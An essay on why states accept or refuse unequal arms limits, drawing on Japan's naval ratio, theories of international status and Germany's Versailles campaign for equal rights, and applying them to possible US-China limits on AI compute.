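# Status, prestige and humiliation in accepting unequal arms and AI compute limits

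## Unequal treaty limits and the question of status

An arms limitation treaty caps the weapons each party may own, and some treaties set a lower cap for one party than for another. Governments have sometimes accepted such terms and sometimes refused them, and Japan did both. In February 1922 it signed the Five-Power Treaty in Washington with the United States, Britain, France and Italy. The treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, three-fifths of the 525,000 tons allowed to the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and by the end of 1936 the naval limits no longer bound it.

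The United States had the steel and shipyards to outbuild Japan by much more than five to three, so the treaty's limit benefited Japan, which makes the second decision look odd. One explanation is that the ratio also showed both Japanese and foreigners where Japan ranked. Governments may one day negotiate limits on the computing power behind artificial intelligence, and if this explanation is right, the same problem could arise there. The gap in computing power between the two leading states is far wider than the gap between any two signatories of 1922.

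### Words for limits and words for rank

An unequal limit is a treaty limit that openly gives one party a lower number or fewer rights than another. The Versailles treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men but did not cap the French army. Negotiators can also write an unequal limit as a ratio, which sets each party's limit in proportion to the others', such as the 5:5:3 ratio set in 1922 for the United States, Britain and Japan. A common ceiling instead sets the same maximum for all parties, though any of them may stay below it. New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

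Parity means equality in some chosen measure of strength, such as the 525,000 tons that Britain and the United States each received in 1922. Formal equality is weaker, requiring only that the text apply the same number or rule to everyone, whatever the effect in practice. The Washington treaty barred all five signatories from building battleships above 35,000 tons, a formally equal rule that most restricted those that had planned the biggest ships. Formal equality can also coexist with a large imbalance in strength. Under a common ceiling of 1,000 missiles, a state that owns 1,000 and a state that can afford 50 have the same right but quite different arsenals.

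Status is harder to define. It refers to shared beliefs about where a state ranks, or about whether it belongs to a select group such as the great powers. In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent reviewed four books on the subject and found agreement that states value certain attributes in common, rank differently on them, and gain particular rights and duties from a high rank. They also found a contradiction between two senses of the word, standing and membership. Standing is a state's position in a ranking, such as Japan's third place among the navies of 1922, while membership is admission to a club, such as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

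A state can rise in standing only if another falls, but a club can admit a member without expelling anyone, although it becomes a little less exclusive. A treaty can also affect standing and membership in opposite ways. Japan accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States, which was a poor result in standing. But it signed as one of five powers whose fleets were worth limiting, and its limit was higher than France's or Italy's, which was a respectable result in membership. Whether the treaty "lowered Japan's status" depends on whether status means standing or membership.

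Prestige is the esteem that a state gains from a visible achievement, possession or role. The Soviet Union gained much prestige by launching Sputnik in 1957. Humiliation is the feeling of having been undeservedly lowered in others' eyes and unable to prevent it. The German delegates of 1919, who received finished terms and could reply only in writing, are a standard example. A government can accept a lower limit than another state's without feeling humiliated if it thinks the limit is fair, and it can resent a generous limit that others dictated.

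### Four reasons to refuse a lower number

A government that rejects a lower limit may simply fear losing a war, and a small difference in a quota can matter a good deal to the outcome. Japanese naval planners had wanted a fleet seventy per cent the size of the American one, and the treaty gave them sixty. According to the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers when every unit can fire on every enemy unit. Seventy per cent of the ships would then give 0.7² = 0.49, or about half, of the enemy's strength, and sixty per cent would give only 0.36. Real fleets do not follow the formula closely, but the ten-point difference, which can look like haggling over rank, could still have mattered militarily to the officers who asked for the higher figure.

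A lower limit that is safe today may also leave the rival better placed later. Suppose a treaty saves one side 10 billion dollars a year and the other 30 billion. Both gain, but the first may still refuse to sign if it expects its rival to spend the extra 20 billion on weapons the treaty does not cover. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

Other refusals have domestic causes. An admiral loses ships and the promotions that go with them, a shipbuilding town loses its orders, and a minister who signs gives the opposition an issue to campaign on. These people can all oppose a treaty without caring about the country's rank, or even about whether the treaty makes the country safer.

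The remaining motive is concern for rank itself. A government may refuse a lower limit because accepting it in a public, written treaty would formally confirm its lower rank. This concern does not always lead to refusal. MacDonald and Parent suggest that scholars have overlooked conditions under which status helps states cooperate and avoid conflict. An unequal treaty that admits the weaker party to a club would be a plausible example.

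The four motives usually occur together, and speeches are poor evidence for telling them apart, because a general who wants a bigger budget may talk about national honour and a minister whose pride is hurt may talk about security. Situations in which the motives would lead to different behaviour are better evidence.

One such situation is the refusal of terms that are materially better than what the government expected without a treaty. If a treaty offers sixty per cent of the rival's strength and the government expects an open race to leave it at forty, fear of weakness is a reason to sign, and a refusal needs another explanation. In hindsight, Japan's exit looks like such a refusal. But leaders in Tokyo may have overrated their chances in a race, in which case they made a mistake about security and the exit is weak evidence of pride.

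A cleaner test of the status motive keeps the numbers fixed and changes only the wording. A government might reject "three-fifths" but then sign a text in which each side announces its own building programme, with the same resulting tonnages. Both texts allow the same fleets, so neither military weakness nor the rival's gains can explain why the government changed its mind. Domestic politics still could, if ministers needed a text they could defend to voters. But voters who object to the wording presumably object to the lower rank it implies, so the motive would still be status, held by voters rather than the cabinet.

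Another way to check whether a state cares more about status or ships is to compare how it reacts to secret and public limits. A secret limit removes just as many ships as a public one, but it should do little harm to status, which depends on shared beliefs. If a state wins an equal right to build and then stays well below the ceiling, the right probably mattered more to it than the ships, unless it was keeping the option to build more in case conditions worsened.

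| Motive for refusing | Same numbers, softer wording | Lower number kept secret | Better security, number still lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military weakness | Still refuses | Still refuses | May sign |
| Rival gains more | Still refuses | Still refuses | May sign if the rival's relative gain shrinks |
| Domestic interest | May sign if voters were the obstacle, not if budgets were | May sign if voters were the obstacle, not if budgets were | Still refuses if the same people lose by it |
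| Rank | May sign | May sign | Still refuses |

Few real cases fit neatly into one row. In 1922, for instance, the United States and Britain also promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. This improved Japan's security without changing the ratio, and Japan signed, as the first row predicts. Security was enough to explain Japan's decision at that moment, but rank may still have mattered to the Japanese.

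### What compute is, and why a treaty might count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes compute as a critical ingredient at every stage, and separates how much exists from who owns it and who uses it.

The basic unit of AI compute is the chip, here meaning a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Designers include Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a 2022 Nvidia chip.

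Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that Huawei's Horinger centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost 6.4 billion dollars. The centre is substantial by Chinese standards, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That implies Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents.

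A training run uses thousands of chips together, often for weeks or months, to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips in 2023 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (Li, 2026), includes a forecast that inference will make up 80 per cent of China's computing market by 2029. If so, a rule that capped only training runs would leave most of the country's chips unrestricted.

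Negotiators worried about the behaviour of AI would count chips because chips are easier to track than models. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy in secret, and its abilities are hard to measure from outside. Chips are physical goods made by a few companies, and nearly all the advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging, which turns finished silicon into a usable part. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that this bottleneck gives investigators customs records to work from. Large data centres are also visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI used with a model of the cooling equipment to follow the growth of Horinger. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

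A compute quota is a treaty limit on the compute that a state or its firms may own or use. It could cap the operations in one training run. It could cap the compute that laboratories use for research but not the compute they use to serve customers, which Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives as an example of how the United States could deliberately slow AI development. Or it could cap a country's total stock of chips. This last form looks most like a limit on warship tonnage, because it produces a single national total that anyone can compare with another country's.

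### The gap between the United States and China

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) put the American advantage in AI compute in April 2026 at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They add up each country's working AI chips, weighting each chip by its performance relative to a standard model. In symbols, the total is C = Σ nᵢeᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of working chips of type i and eᵢ is the relative performance of one such chip.

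In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records, with an allowance for China's own production, that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Other estimates from that autumn are close. Parrack gave a ratio of about 9 to 1 on 29 October, and two weeks later the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put US capacity at roughly seven times China's.

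The estimate of seven to nine is lower than the estimate of nine to twelve, but this does not show that China has been catching up, because one counts a working stock and the other counts deliveries over several years. 何 reports from the same Epoch data that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

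All of these ratios are uncertain, mostly on the Chinese side. For Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025, Phillips-Robins and Tan cite an American government estimate of 200,000 and an estimate of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The range for smuggling is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. If the ratio is 9 to 1 at the median smuggling estimate, then with everything else fixed it is about 11 to 1 at the low end and about 6 to 1 at the high end. The weights are also uncertain, because a chip's rated speed may not match its real performance. Epoch AI gives this caution in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* when it compares Huawei and Nvidia as suppliers to China.

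The choice of unit matters even more than the errors. China has about 18 per cent of the world's chips by number but only about 10 per cent by performance, because it depends on weaker chips and faces export controls. Li quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave China 21 per cent of "global computing capacity" and the United States 46 per cent, a ratio of 2.2 to 1 in favour of the United States. Li does not define that capacity, which probably includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips. It is also unclear whose compute it is when an American company owns a data centre in a third country and a Chinese company rents it. A delegation that cared about rank would have good reason to dispute all of this before anyone proposed a limit.

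American officials and analysts already discuss the ratio of American to Chinese compute as something to manage. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this is too generous and would aim for a lead of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would permit sales only while the United States has at least ten times China's data-centre compute. Washington can set export rules like these without Beijing's consent, but a treaty would require it. A treaty that froze holdings at 9 to 1 would limit China to about 11 per cent of the American total, compared with the 60 per cent that Japan accepted in 1922.

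## What theories of status predict about unequal limits

Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American tonnage in 1922 and rejected the same fraction in 1934, so the size of a limit alone doesn't determine whether a government signs. Political scientists who study status disagree about what else matters. Most of them write about rising powers in general, but each of their theories has implications for when a state will agree to have less than a rival.

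### Borrowing from psychology

Much of this work starts from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain how people cope with belonging to a low-status group. Some people leave and join a better-regarded group, which psychologists call social mobility. Others stay and try to raise the whole group's standing on a measure that everyone already values, which is called social competition. In social creativity, members try to win respect for a different measure.

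Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko applied these strategies to states. In their account, a state pursues mobility by imitating the leading powers to join their group, competition by building weapons or an empire, and creativity by promoting a new measure of greatness. A government offered a small naval quota might therefore accept it to join the leading powers, refuse it and build more ships, or argue that fleets no longer make a country great. Larson and Shevchenko expect states to compete when the leading powers seem unwilling to admit them.

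Steven Ward, a political scientist, thinks that this version misreads the psychology. In the *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* by Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), a discussion of his own book, Ward points out that social mobility originally meant a person leaving a group, and a state cannot leave itself. The history also fits badly, because if closed clubs caused arms races, Germany's pessimism about British recognition should have come before its naval buildup. Germany began building battleships and seeking an empire to raise its rank in the 1890s, almost two decades before its elites grew deeply pessimistic about that recognition.

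### Blocked ambitions and hardliners

Ward's own theory, in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), centres on what he calls status immobility, people's belief that the international order itself obstructs their country's ambitions and that good behaviour within it will never remove the obstacle. This belief changes policy through domestic politics. Each time foreign governments rebuff a claim to equal rank, nationalists can cite the rebuff as proof that cooperation earns nothing, and moderates find cooperation harder to defend in public. Hardliners may then convert the leaders, frighten them into a tougher policy, or replace them.

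Ward also separates complaints about a state's share of something, such as territory or tonnage, from complaints about the rules and institutions themselves. A government with only the first complaint would ask for seventy per cent instead of sixty, and a better offer could satisfy it. A government with both complaints, which Ward calls a radical revisionist, wants to be rid of the whole arrangement, and a better offer may come too late. In Ward's account, such a government leaves to express anger at an order that seems rigged, whether or not leaving wins anyone's respect.

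This implies that a state may sign an unequal treaty as long as its moderates can argue that cooperation is bringing results, and may later refuse the same terms. The insults that lead it to refuse may be unrelated to weapons.

Ward looks for evidence at turning points. For instance, he argues that Kaiser Wilhelm II called the German war council of December 1912 because he was angry that Britain would not take Germany's claim to equality seriously. Other scholars had explained the council by the growth of Russian power. Kanti Bajpai, reviewing the book in Wohlforth and colleagues, objected that its rising powers also wanted territory, arms and trade, and that Ward concedes these motives played a role but cannot say how large it was. Xiaoyu Pu, another reviewer, raised a similar doubt about China, arguing that American efforts to contain its technology could turn Beijing against the existing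 order by hurting its interests, regardless of their effect on its rank.

Ward answers that he explains only particular changes of course, such as Japan's exit from the League of Nations in 1933, from which it stood to gain nothing concrete. That defence is reasonable for the League but applies less easily to arms treaties, because a state that leaves one always gains something concrete, the freedom to build.

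### Open clubs and fair rules

Rohan Mukherjee of the London School of Economics emphasizes how the great powers design their institutions. In *Ascending Order* (2022), he argues that rising powers want equal status with the established ones, and that open membership and fair procedures lead them to cooperate even with an order that constrains them.

In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order*, Mukherjee defines openness as how easily newcomers can become leaders of an institution. The International Monetary Fund is fairly open because it ties votes to economic power, while the UN Security Council admits no new permanent members. An institution is procedurally fair if it treats the rising power and the great powers impartially. The General Assembly, where every country has one vote, is fairer in this sense than the Security Council with its vetoes. The two conditions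 yield four predictions, which Mukherjee explains in LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022).

| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new leaders | Cooperates, even at material cost | Tries to reframe the rules |
| Closed to new leaders | Tries to widen the criteria for leadership | Challenges the institution |

An unequal limit has no obvious place in this table. According to *The Delusion of Peak China*, an essay that sets out the same theory, a fair institution does not single out a rising power as inferior, and a lower number arguably does single it out. But a state can take a full part in setting its own lower number. Mukherjee emphasises Japan's participation in the Washington conference, where it negotiated as one of the "Big Three". On that reading, a state would accept a ratio more easily if it had helped to negotiate it than if outsiders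 had dictated it.

Mukherjee also uses the theory to explain why the United States rejected a formally equal rule, the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering (licensing private ships to attack enemy trade). He traces the refusal to a sense of betrayal, because the European powers had turned down an American proposal and then adopted its principles with this ban attached. But he also says that private ships were America's only realistic route to becoming a major naval power, so security concerns explain the refusal about as well.

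China offers a better comparison, because the same government behaves differently in different institutions at the same time. In Mukherjee's account, it cooperates in the Security Council, seeks reform of the IMF, and challenges human rights institutions that it considers closed to its leadership and biased against it. But China also has reasons other than status to value its Security Council veto, and Mukherjee accepts in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023) that material interests, outside options and domestic concerns are valid explanations too.

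In a 2023 review of Mukherjee's *Ascending Order*, Ward praised the archival work but attacked the theory. Mukherjee treats each state as a single rational actor that tries to maximise its status, yet his chapter on Japan describes militarists gaining influence at the expense of moderates as evidence mounted that Japan was being excluded. He also redefines the psychologists' terms, using "social mobility" to mean cooperating with an institution and "social competition" to mean breaking its rules or leaving it. An article he cites for the new meaning of "social mobility" mentions neither mobility nor cooperation.

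Ward's most damaging criticism is of the motive Mukherjee gives for leaving a treaty. Status depends on recognition by others, and a state that leaves may be stigmatized and isolated instead. A rational state seeking status would need some reason to expect a better result, and Mukherjee does not show that withdrawal ever raised a state's rank. The criticism weakens the prediction about cooperation less, because a government that accepts a lower limit to join a club clearly can gain recognition when the other members admit it.

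### Trading weapons for a seat

Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, distinguishes two ways a state can claim great-power rank. Under assertion, it builds up visible strength to make others acknowledge its rank, and may end up with forces better suited to display than to war. Under restraint, it gives up some military strength in return for recognition. A state may also accept limits for economic reasons, such as a need for foreign loans, and Oh expects restraint to be most likely when status and economic motives are both present.

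A state can keep accepting unequal limits after being insulted. Japan suffered racial humiliations in 1919 and 1924 that, on Ward's or Mukherjee's theory, should have turned it against the naval limits sooner than they did. Oh attributes the delay to an idea of what made Japan great, which civilian and military leaders shared and which justified giving up ships. Such a consensus collapses when a shock contradicts what most of society expected and a rival idea is available. The policy of restraint need not have caused the shock, as long as people blame it along with everything else the old leaders stood for.

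Ward would therefore look for foreign rebuffs as the warning sign in a state that has accepted a lower limit, while Oh would look for a domestic disaster, such as a depression, that discredits the people who signed. A historian who knows the outcome can easily find "elite consensus" in a country that signed and its absence in one that left, so Oh's theory makes a prediction only if there is evidence of elite agreement from before the decision.

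Part of the dispute comes from the contradiction MacDonald and Parent found between status as standing and status as membership. When a state gives up ships in exchange for a seat, its leaders may care about the seat while its newspapers focus on the ratio of ships. MacDonald and Parent also complained in 2021 that scholars neglected cooperation, a gap that Mukherjee and Oh have partly addressed.

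MacDonald and Parent, quoted in Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025), write that researchers disagree about whether states earn status by the impressive means they possess or by the virtuous ends they pursue. If ends count, a state could gain status by accepting a lower limit. Røren argues in *International Security* that states seek recognition from particular "social clubs", each with its own criteria, and rarely from the whole world. The same low quota might therefore embarrass a government among naval powers but earn it credit among states that value restraint.

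### Rankings for use at home

Jonathan Mercer doubts that states can win or lose much prestige abroad, and advises them to stop chasing it. In *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017), he argues that policymakers do not analyse their own country's prestige because they feel they already know it. They take their pride or shame as evidence of what foreigners think. Foreign governments, meanwhile, have incentives to explain away whatever the country has done. Beaumont's *The Grammar of Status Competition* (2020) summarises the argument as one about relative status, in which a rival that gives credit for a good performance weakens its own position.

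If Mercer is right, neither a lower treaty limit nor a seat among the great powers does much to change a state's prestige abroad. Governments might still act as though both mattered. Leaders who mistake their own shame for lost prestige will refuse the lower limit, and those who mistake their pride for prestige will make sacrifices to get the seat. Mercer's argument therefore bears more on whether states are wise to pursue prestige than on whether they do.

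Paul Beaumont agrees that foreign recognition is hard to obtain, but thinks governments can still sensibly pursue status for the sake of their audience at home. Governments and their critics constantly tell the public where the country ranks and by what measure. These rankings can win or lose support for a policy even if no foreigner agrees with them.

Beaumont identifies the rankings by their wording. A speaker may compare countries on some measure, use a label that implies a rank, such as "great power" or "laggard", or describe world politics as a sport with winners and losers. In the 2000s, for instance, the British government called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament while it was acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few people abroad accepted the claim, but it helped justify the weapons to anti-nuclear supporters at home.

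A government that wants to sign an unequal treaty can therefore look for a measure on which its country compares well. Its opponents can present even a treaty with equal totals as a defeat by pointing to a category in which the rival has more. Beaumont applies this idea to American positions in the missile talks of the 1970s, among other cases. Both sides often have plenty of room to argue. Mercer found that when Britain won the Boer War in 1902, some of its political elite thought that projecting power so far had raised the country's status, while others thought that its "uncivilized" tactics had lowered it.

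The theory is so flexible that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Beaumont accepts that finding a ranking in a debate does not prove that the ranking affected the decision.

Anne Clunan, another of Ward's reviewers, stressed a state's view of itself over recognition by others. Ward replied that if recognition did not matter, countries could simply declare themselves great and status would cause little conflict. Under Beaumont's theory, states can do a good deal of such declaring. The two views may suit different cases. A government has much more room to invent its own status when the title is vague, such as "leader in disarmament", than when a treaty assigns 5 to one country and 3 to another. The opposition can also cite the treaty's numbers as a ranking that foreign governments have signed.

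### A bargain with a price on rank

A numerical example can show when concern for rank would prevent a treaty and when it would only change the terms. Suppose states A and B are dividing 100 units of permitted military strength. Without a treaty they would race, and both expect A to end with 80 units and B with 20. Each would lose the equivalent of 8 units by racing, so the race is worth 72 to A and 12 to B. B should then accept any treaty share of 12 or more, and A should concede up to 28 because it needs at least 72 for itself. Shares for B from 12 to 28 form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to having none. The range is 16 units wide because that is how much the two sides together would lose by racing.

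Now suppose B suffers a loss of status s if the treaty publishes a lower number for it than for A, and gains a benefit m from joining the signatories. B accepts a share x if x − s + m ≥ 12, so x must be at least 12 + s − m. A's maximum remains 28, so a deal is possible only if s − m is at most 16.

| Status cost (s) | Membership benefit (m) | Least B accepts | Most A concedes | Bargaining range |
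|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 28 | 12 to 28 |
| 10 | 0 | 22 | 28 | 22 to 28 |
| 20 | 0 | 32 | 28 | None |
| 20 | 5 | 27 | 28 | 27 to 28 |

A status loss of 10 units does not prevent the treaty, but A has to offer more. If the loss is 20, B rejects even 28 units and chooses a race worth 12. An observer who ignored status would think B had given up 16 units.

A membership benefit of 5 makes the treaty better for B than the race, but only while B continues to receive it. Established powers have a reason to withhold it because, as Mukherjee notes, a bigger club is less prestigious. If B signs for 27 units and the other members then stop treating it as one of them, the treaty is worth 27 − 20 = 7 to B, which is less than the race. B then has reason to leave, even though no number in the treaty has changed.

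These results depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that every unit is worth the same. Suppose instead that B's first 10 units secure a basic deterrent and each later unit is worth half as much. The race is then worth only 7 to B (10 + 5 − 8), and without a status cost B would accept a share as small as 7. But offsetting a status cost now takes more units. A status cost of 10 raises B's minimum to 24, and no deal is possible if the status cost is above 12.

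The loss of status is also fixed, so B minds a share of 12 exactly as much as a share of 49. If B instead loses a quarter of a unit for every unit by which A's share exceeds its own, the smallest share B will accept is about 25. Concessions then both strengthen B and narrow the gap. The reason for the number may also matter. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes fairness as equality from fairness as equity, or proportion. A lower share might be less humiliating if it follows from a formula for all parties than if it is simply a fixed number.

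Losing a race is also humbling. If B expected to feel 6 units of shame from visibly falling behind, the treaty would add only 14 more, and B's minimum in the third row would fall from 32 to 26.

Finally, the example assumes that A takes no pleasure in its higher number. If status is a strict ranking, A may gain what B loses. If A values the higher place at 20 units, matching B's loss of 20, it would concede up to 48 units. The range of possible agreements then runs from 32 to 48, as wide as it was without status. Concern for rank gives B more units and A more honour, and the treaty survives. It fails only if B's dislike of the lower place exceeds A's enjoyment of the higher one by more than 16 units, or if A's own public will not let it concede the extra units.

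## Germany's demand for equal rights under the Versailles arms limits, 1919 to 1935

Germany is an obvious test of whether a state minds a dictated limit more than one it helped to write, because it lived under both. The victors of the First World War imposed arms limits on Germany in the Versailles treaty of 1919. In 1935 Germany itself proposed to limit its navy to 35 per cent of British tonnage. Between those dates its diplomats campaigned for equality of rights (*Gleichberechtigung*), meaning that any arms rules binding Germany should bind other states too.

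### The limits and their stated purpose

Part V of the treaty contained the military clauses. Most of the limits below come from two US State Department chapters in an annotated edition of the treaty, *Effectives and cadres of the German Army* and *Naval clauses*. The Spectator (1919) listed the banned land weapons when the terms became public in May.

| Subject | Limit on Germany |
|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 men in ten divisions, with at most 4,000 officers |
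| Recruitment and command | No conscription and no General Staff |
| Navy | 15,000 men, 6 battleships, 6 light cruisers, 12 destroyers, 12 torpedo boats |
| New battleships | Replacements only, of at most 10,000 tons each |
| Banned weapons | Submarines, military aircraft, tanks, armoured cars, poison gas |

The treaty allowed the army only to keep order at home and guard the frontiers. The German parliament accepted these terms under threat of invasion and a continued blockade, according to the document collection German History in Documents and Images.

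Part V of the Treaty of Versailles opens with Germany's promise to observe the arms limits in order to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (Harvard Law School, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919, the text prosecutors later used at Nuremberg).

The German delegation had offered to accept the main ideas of Part V, including the end of conscription, if Germany could join the League of Nations at once as an equal and if other states did the same within two years. It also offered to hand over all its battleships, more than the Allies had demanded. The Allies refused. They called the limits "first steps" towards general disarmament, but held Germany responsible for the pre-war arms race and insisted that it disarm first and unconditionally.

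The offer suggests that Germany cared more about equal standing than about ships, but Germany was also bankrupt and had just lost a war, so it had little use for old battleships.

During the peace conference, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, wrote in *Lloyd George negotiating Memorandum* that it was "idle" to limit Germany's arms permanently unless the victors limited their own as well. He added that Germany would first have to prove it had given up its imperialist ambitions. Thirteen years later, governments were still arguing over whether equality or proof of good behaviour should come first.

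### From a preamble to a legal claim

Germany argued that it had agreed to disarm so that everyone could. It claimed that because it had done its part and other countries had not, they were obliged either to disarm to its level or to release it from the limits.

The last step is the weakest, because the preamble gives a purpose but sets no deadline or level for anyone else, and Part V has no clause that frees Germany if the others fail to follow. The British government made this objection in a September 1932 statement, which a New Zealand newspaper printed (Papers Past, *Equality in Arms*). Britain maintained that Part V remained binding until the parties agreed to end it. But it did not deny that the German limits were supposed to lead to general ones, and it treated the German claim as an appeal for fairness. Lloyd George, by then out of office, accused the victors that month of shamelessly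 breaking faith (Papers Past, *German Arms Demand*).

Germany had not fully complied with the treaty either. In March 1931 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the treaty, was still dissatisfied with German compliance on the size of the army and the police.

At the end of August 1932 Germany set out its demands in a paper for the French government, which the US State Department published in translation. Germany divided equality into three parts and refused to bargain over two of them. It insisted that a new disarmament convention replace Part V of the Versailles treaty entirely and bind Germany for the same period as everyone else, with no special restrictions afterwards. Otherwise, Germany argued, it would remain a "second-class nation".

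The third part, the actual forces, was negotiable. Germany would give up any weapon that every other state gave up. For the first few years it would accept modest changes, such as more flexible terms of service and a militia with short training. The paper also said that Germans felt the existing discrimination "as a humiliation".

The paper is consistent with a government that wanted its dignity back and with one that wanted the option to rearm. The order of these demands looks like good evidence of concern for status, because a government that cared only about the size of its army would presumably have bargained hardest over numbers. But equal legal form also had military value. Unlike Part V, the new convention would have an expiry date. If it replaced Part V and later lapsed, Germany could build as large an army as it liked without breaking a treaty.

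Germany also risked little by offering to accept the Versailles limits if everyone else did, because nobody expected France to cut its army to 100,000 men.

### Out of the Geneva conference and back

The Geneva Disarmament Conference opened on 2 February 1932 with about sixty states. Two weeks later Germany proposed a single system of disarmament for all countries, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarises American diplomatic correspondence from that year. In April Chancellor Heinrich Brüning privately discussed a partial solution with American and British leaders. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, thought France and Germany had made a start towards compromise. Then French politics and the illness of the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, delayed the talks, and Brüning lost office at the end of May.

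In July the conference considered a resolution recording its progress. The resolution left open whether Germany would come under the new rules or remain under Part V. An American delegate warned the Germans that a veto would damage their reputation abroad, but they voted against it. The vote on 23 July was 41 in favour and 2 against, with 8 abstentions. In September Germany stayed away from the conference's steering committee because its claim to equality remained unmet.

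In its statement of 18 September, the British government distinguished questions of status from questions of quantity. It acknowledged that status touched "national pride and dignity" and kept old resentments alive, but criticised Germany for raising the matter so soon after its creditors had made large concessions.

Diplomats discussed a compromise that would have been a good test of German motives. Germany would be allowed "sample types", a few examples of the weapons that Versailles banned and a new convention might allow to others. A handful of tanks would have helped the army to train but barely changed the military balance, and would have ended the embarrassment of a complete ban. If Germany had settled for samples, status would be the likelier motive. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, mentioned the idea to his German counterpart, Konstantin von Neurath, but raised many objections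 to it himself.

Germany accepted a British invitation to talks in London but then refused to meet in Geneva, which France preferred, perhaps because that would have looked like a return to the conference. It gave way in December, and on the 11th Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States signed a declaration promising Germany and the other states disarmed by the peace treaties "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". According to *Agreement at Geneva*, a press report on Papers Past, the powers also agreed to reduce arms in stages and to seek a European promise never to settle disputes by force. Germany agreed to return to the conference.

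The declaration changed the wording but did not allow Germany any more soldiers or guns. Germany still ended its refusal and returned to the talks, as a government concerned about its rank would. This is only weak evidence of such concern, because Germany gave up nothing by returning and could leave again. Its delegation was already hinting that it would leave if the practical arrangements were disappointing.

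### The French objection

France had a reason other than rank to resist equality. Germany had about 65 million people to France's roughly 42 million, and more heavy industry. If the same rules applied to both countries and then lapsed, Germany would probably become stronger than France. In September 1932 the French prime minister, Édouard Herriot, told the American ambassador about reports that Germany had secret stores of arms and was buying banned weapons from Russia and the Netherlands.

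France proposed a route to equality in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932). The home armies of continental Europe would become short-service forces without powerful tanks or mobile artillery, and each state would keep a small professional contingent with heavier weapons at the League's disposal. Inspectors would visit at least once a year, and the members would have to help any state that came under attack. Germany's military status would gradually approach that of the others, without any rearmament.

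The American embassy in Berlin reported that Germans were hostile to the French plan and saw it as a way to protect France by preserving the existing order. The plan would also have abolished Germany's long-service professional army, which could train and lead a much larger one. A German general could therefore dislike the French version of equality for purely military reasons.

The December declaration mentioned both equality and security without settling which came first. France could read it as a promise of equality once Europe was secure, and Germany as equality already granted.

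### Hitler leaves

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, seven weeks after the declaration. In March Britain submitted the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which proposed home armies of 200,000 men each for Germany, France, Italy and Poland. This would have doubled the German army and made it formally equal to France's by the most visible measure, though France could keep additional troops for its colonies.

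The argument then turned to timing, and by the autumn the other powers wanted a first stage of several years in which Germany would show that it was peaceful. Cordell Hull, Stimson's successor, defended this idea in a telegram of 8 October, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* (1933). He complained that the Germans emphasised the declaration's promise of equality and ignored its half about security. Hull sympathised with eventual equality, but only if the heavily armed states reduced their arms towards Germany's level.

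On 14 October Germany walked out of the conference and announced that it would leave the League. A month later the government, which had banned every party but the Nazis, held a referendum on the decision and reported that 95 per cent of voters had approved.

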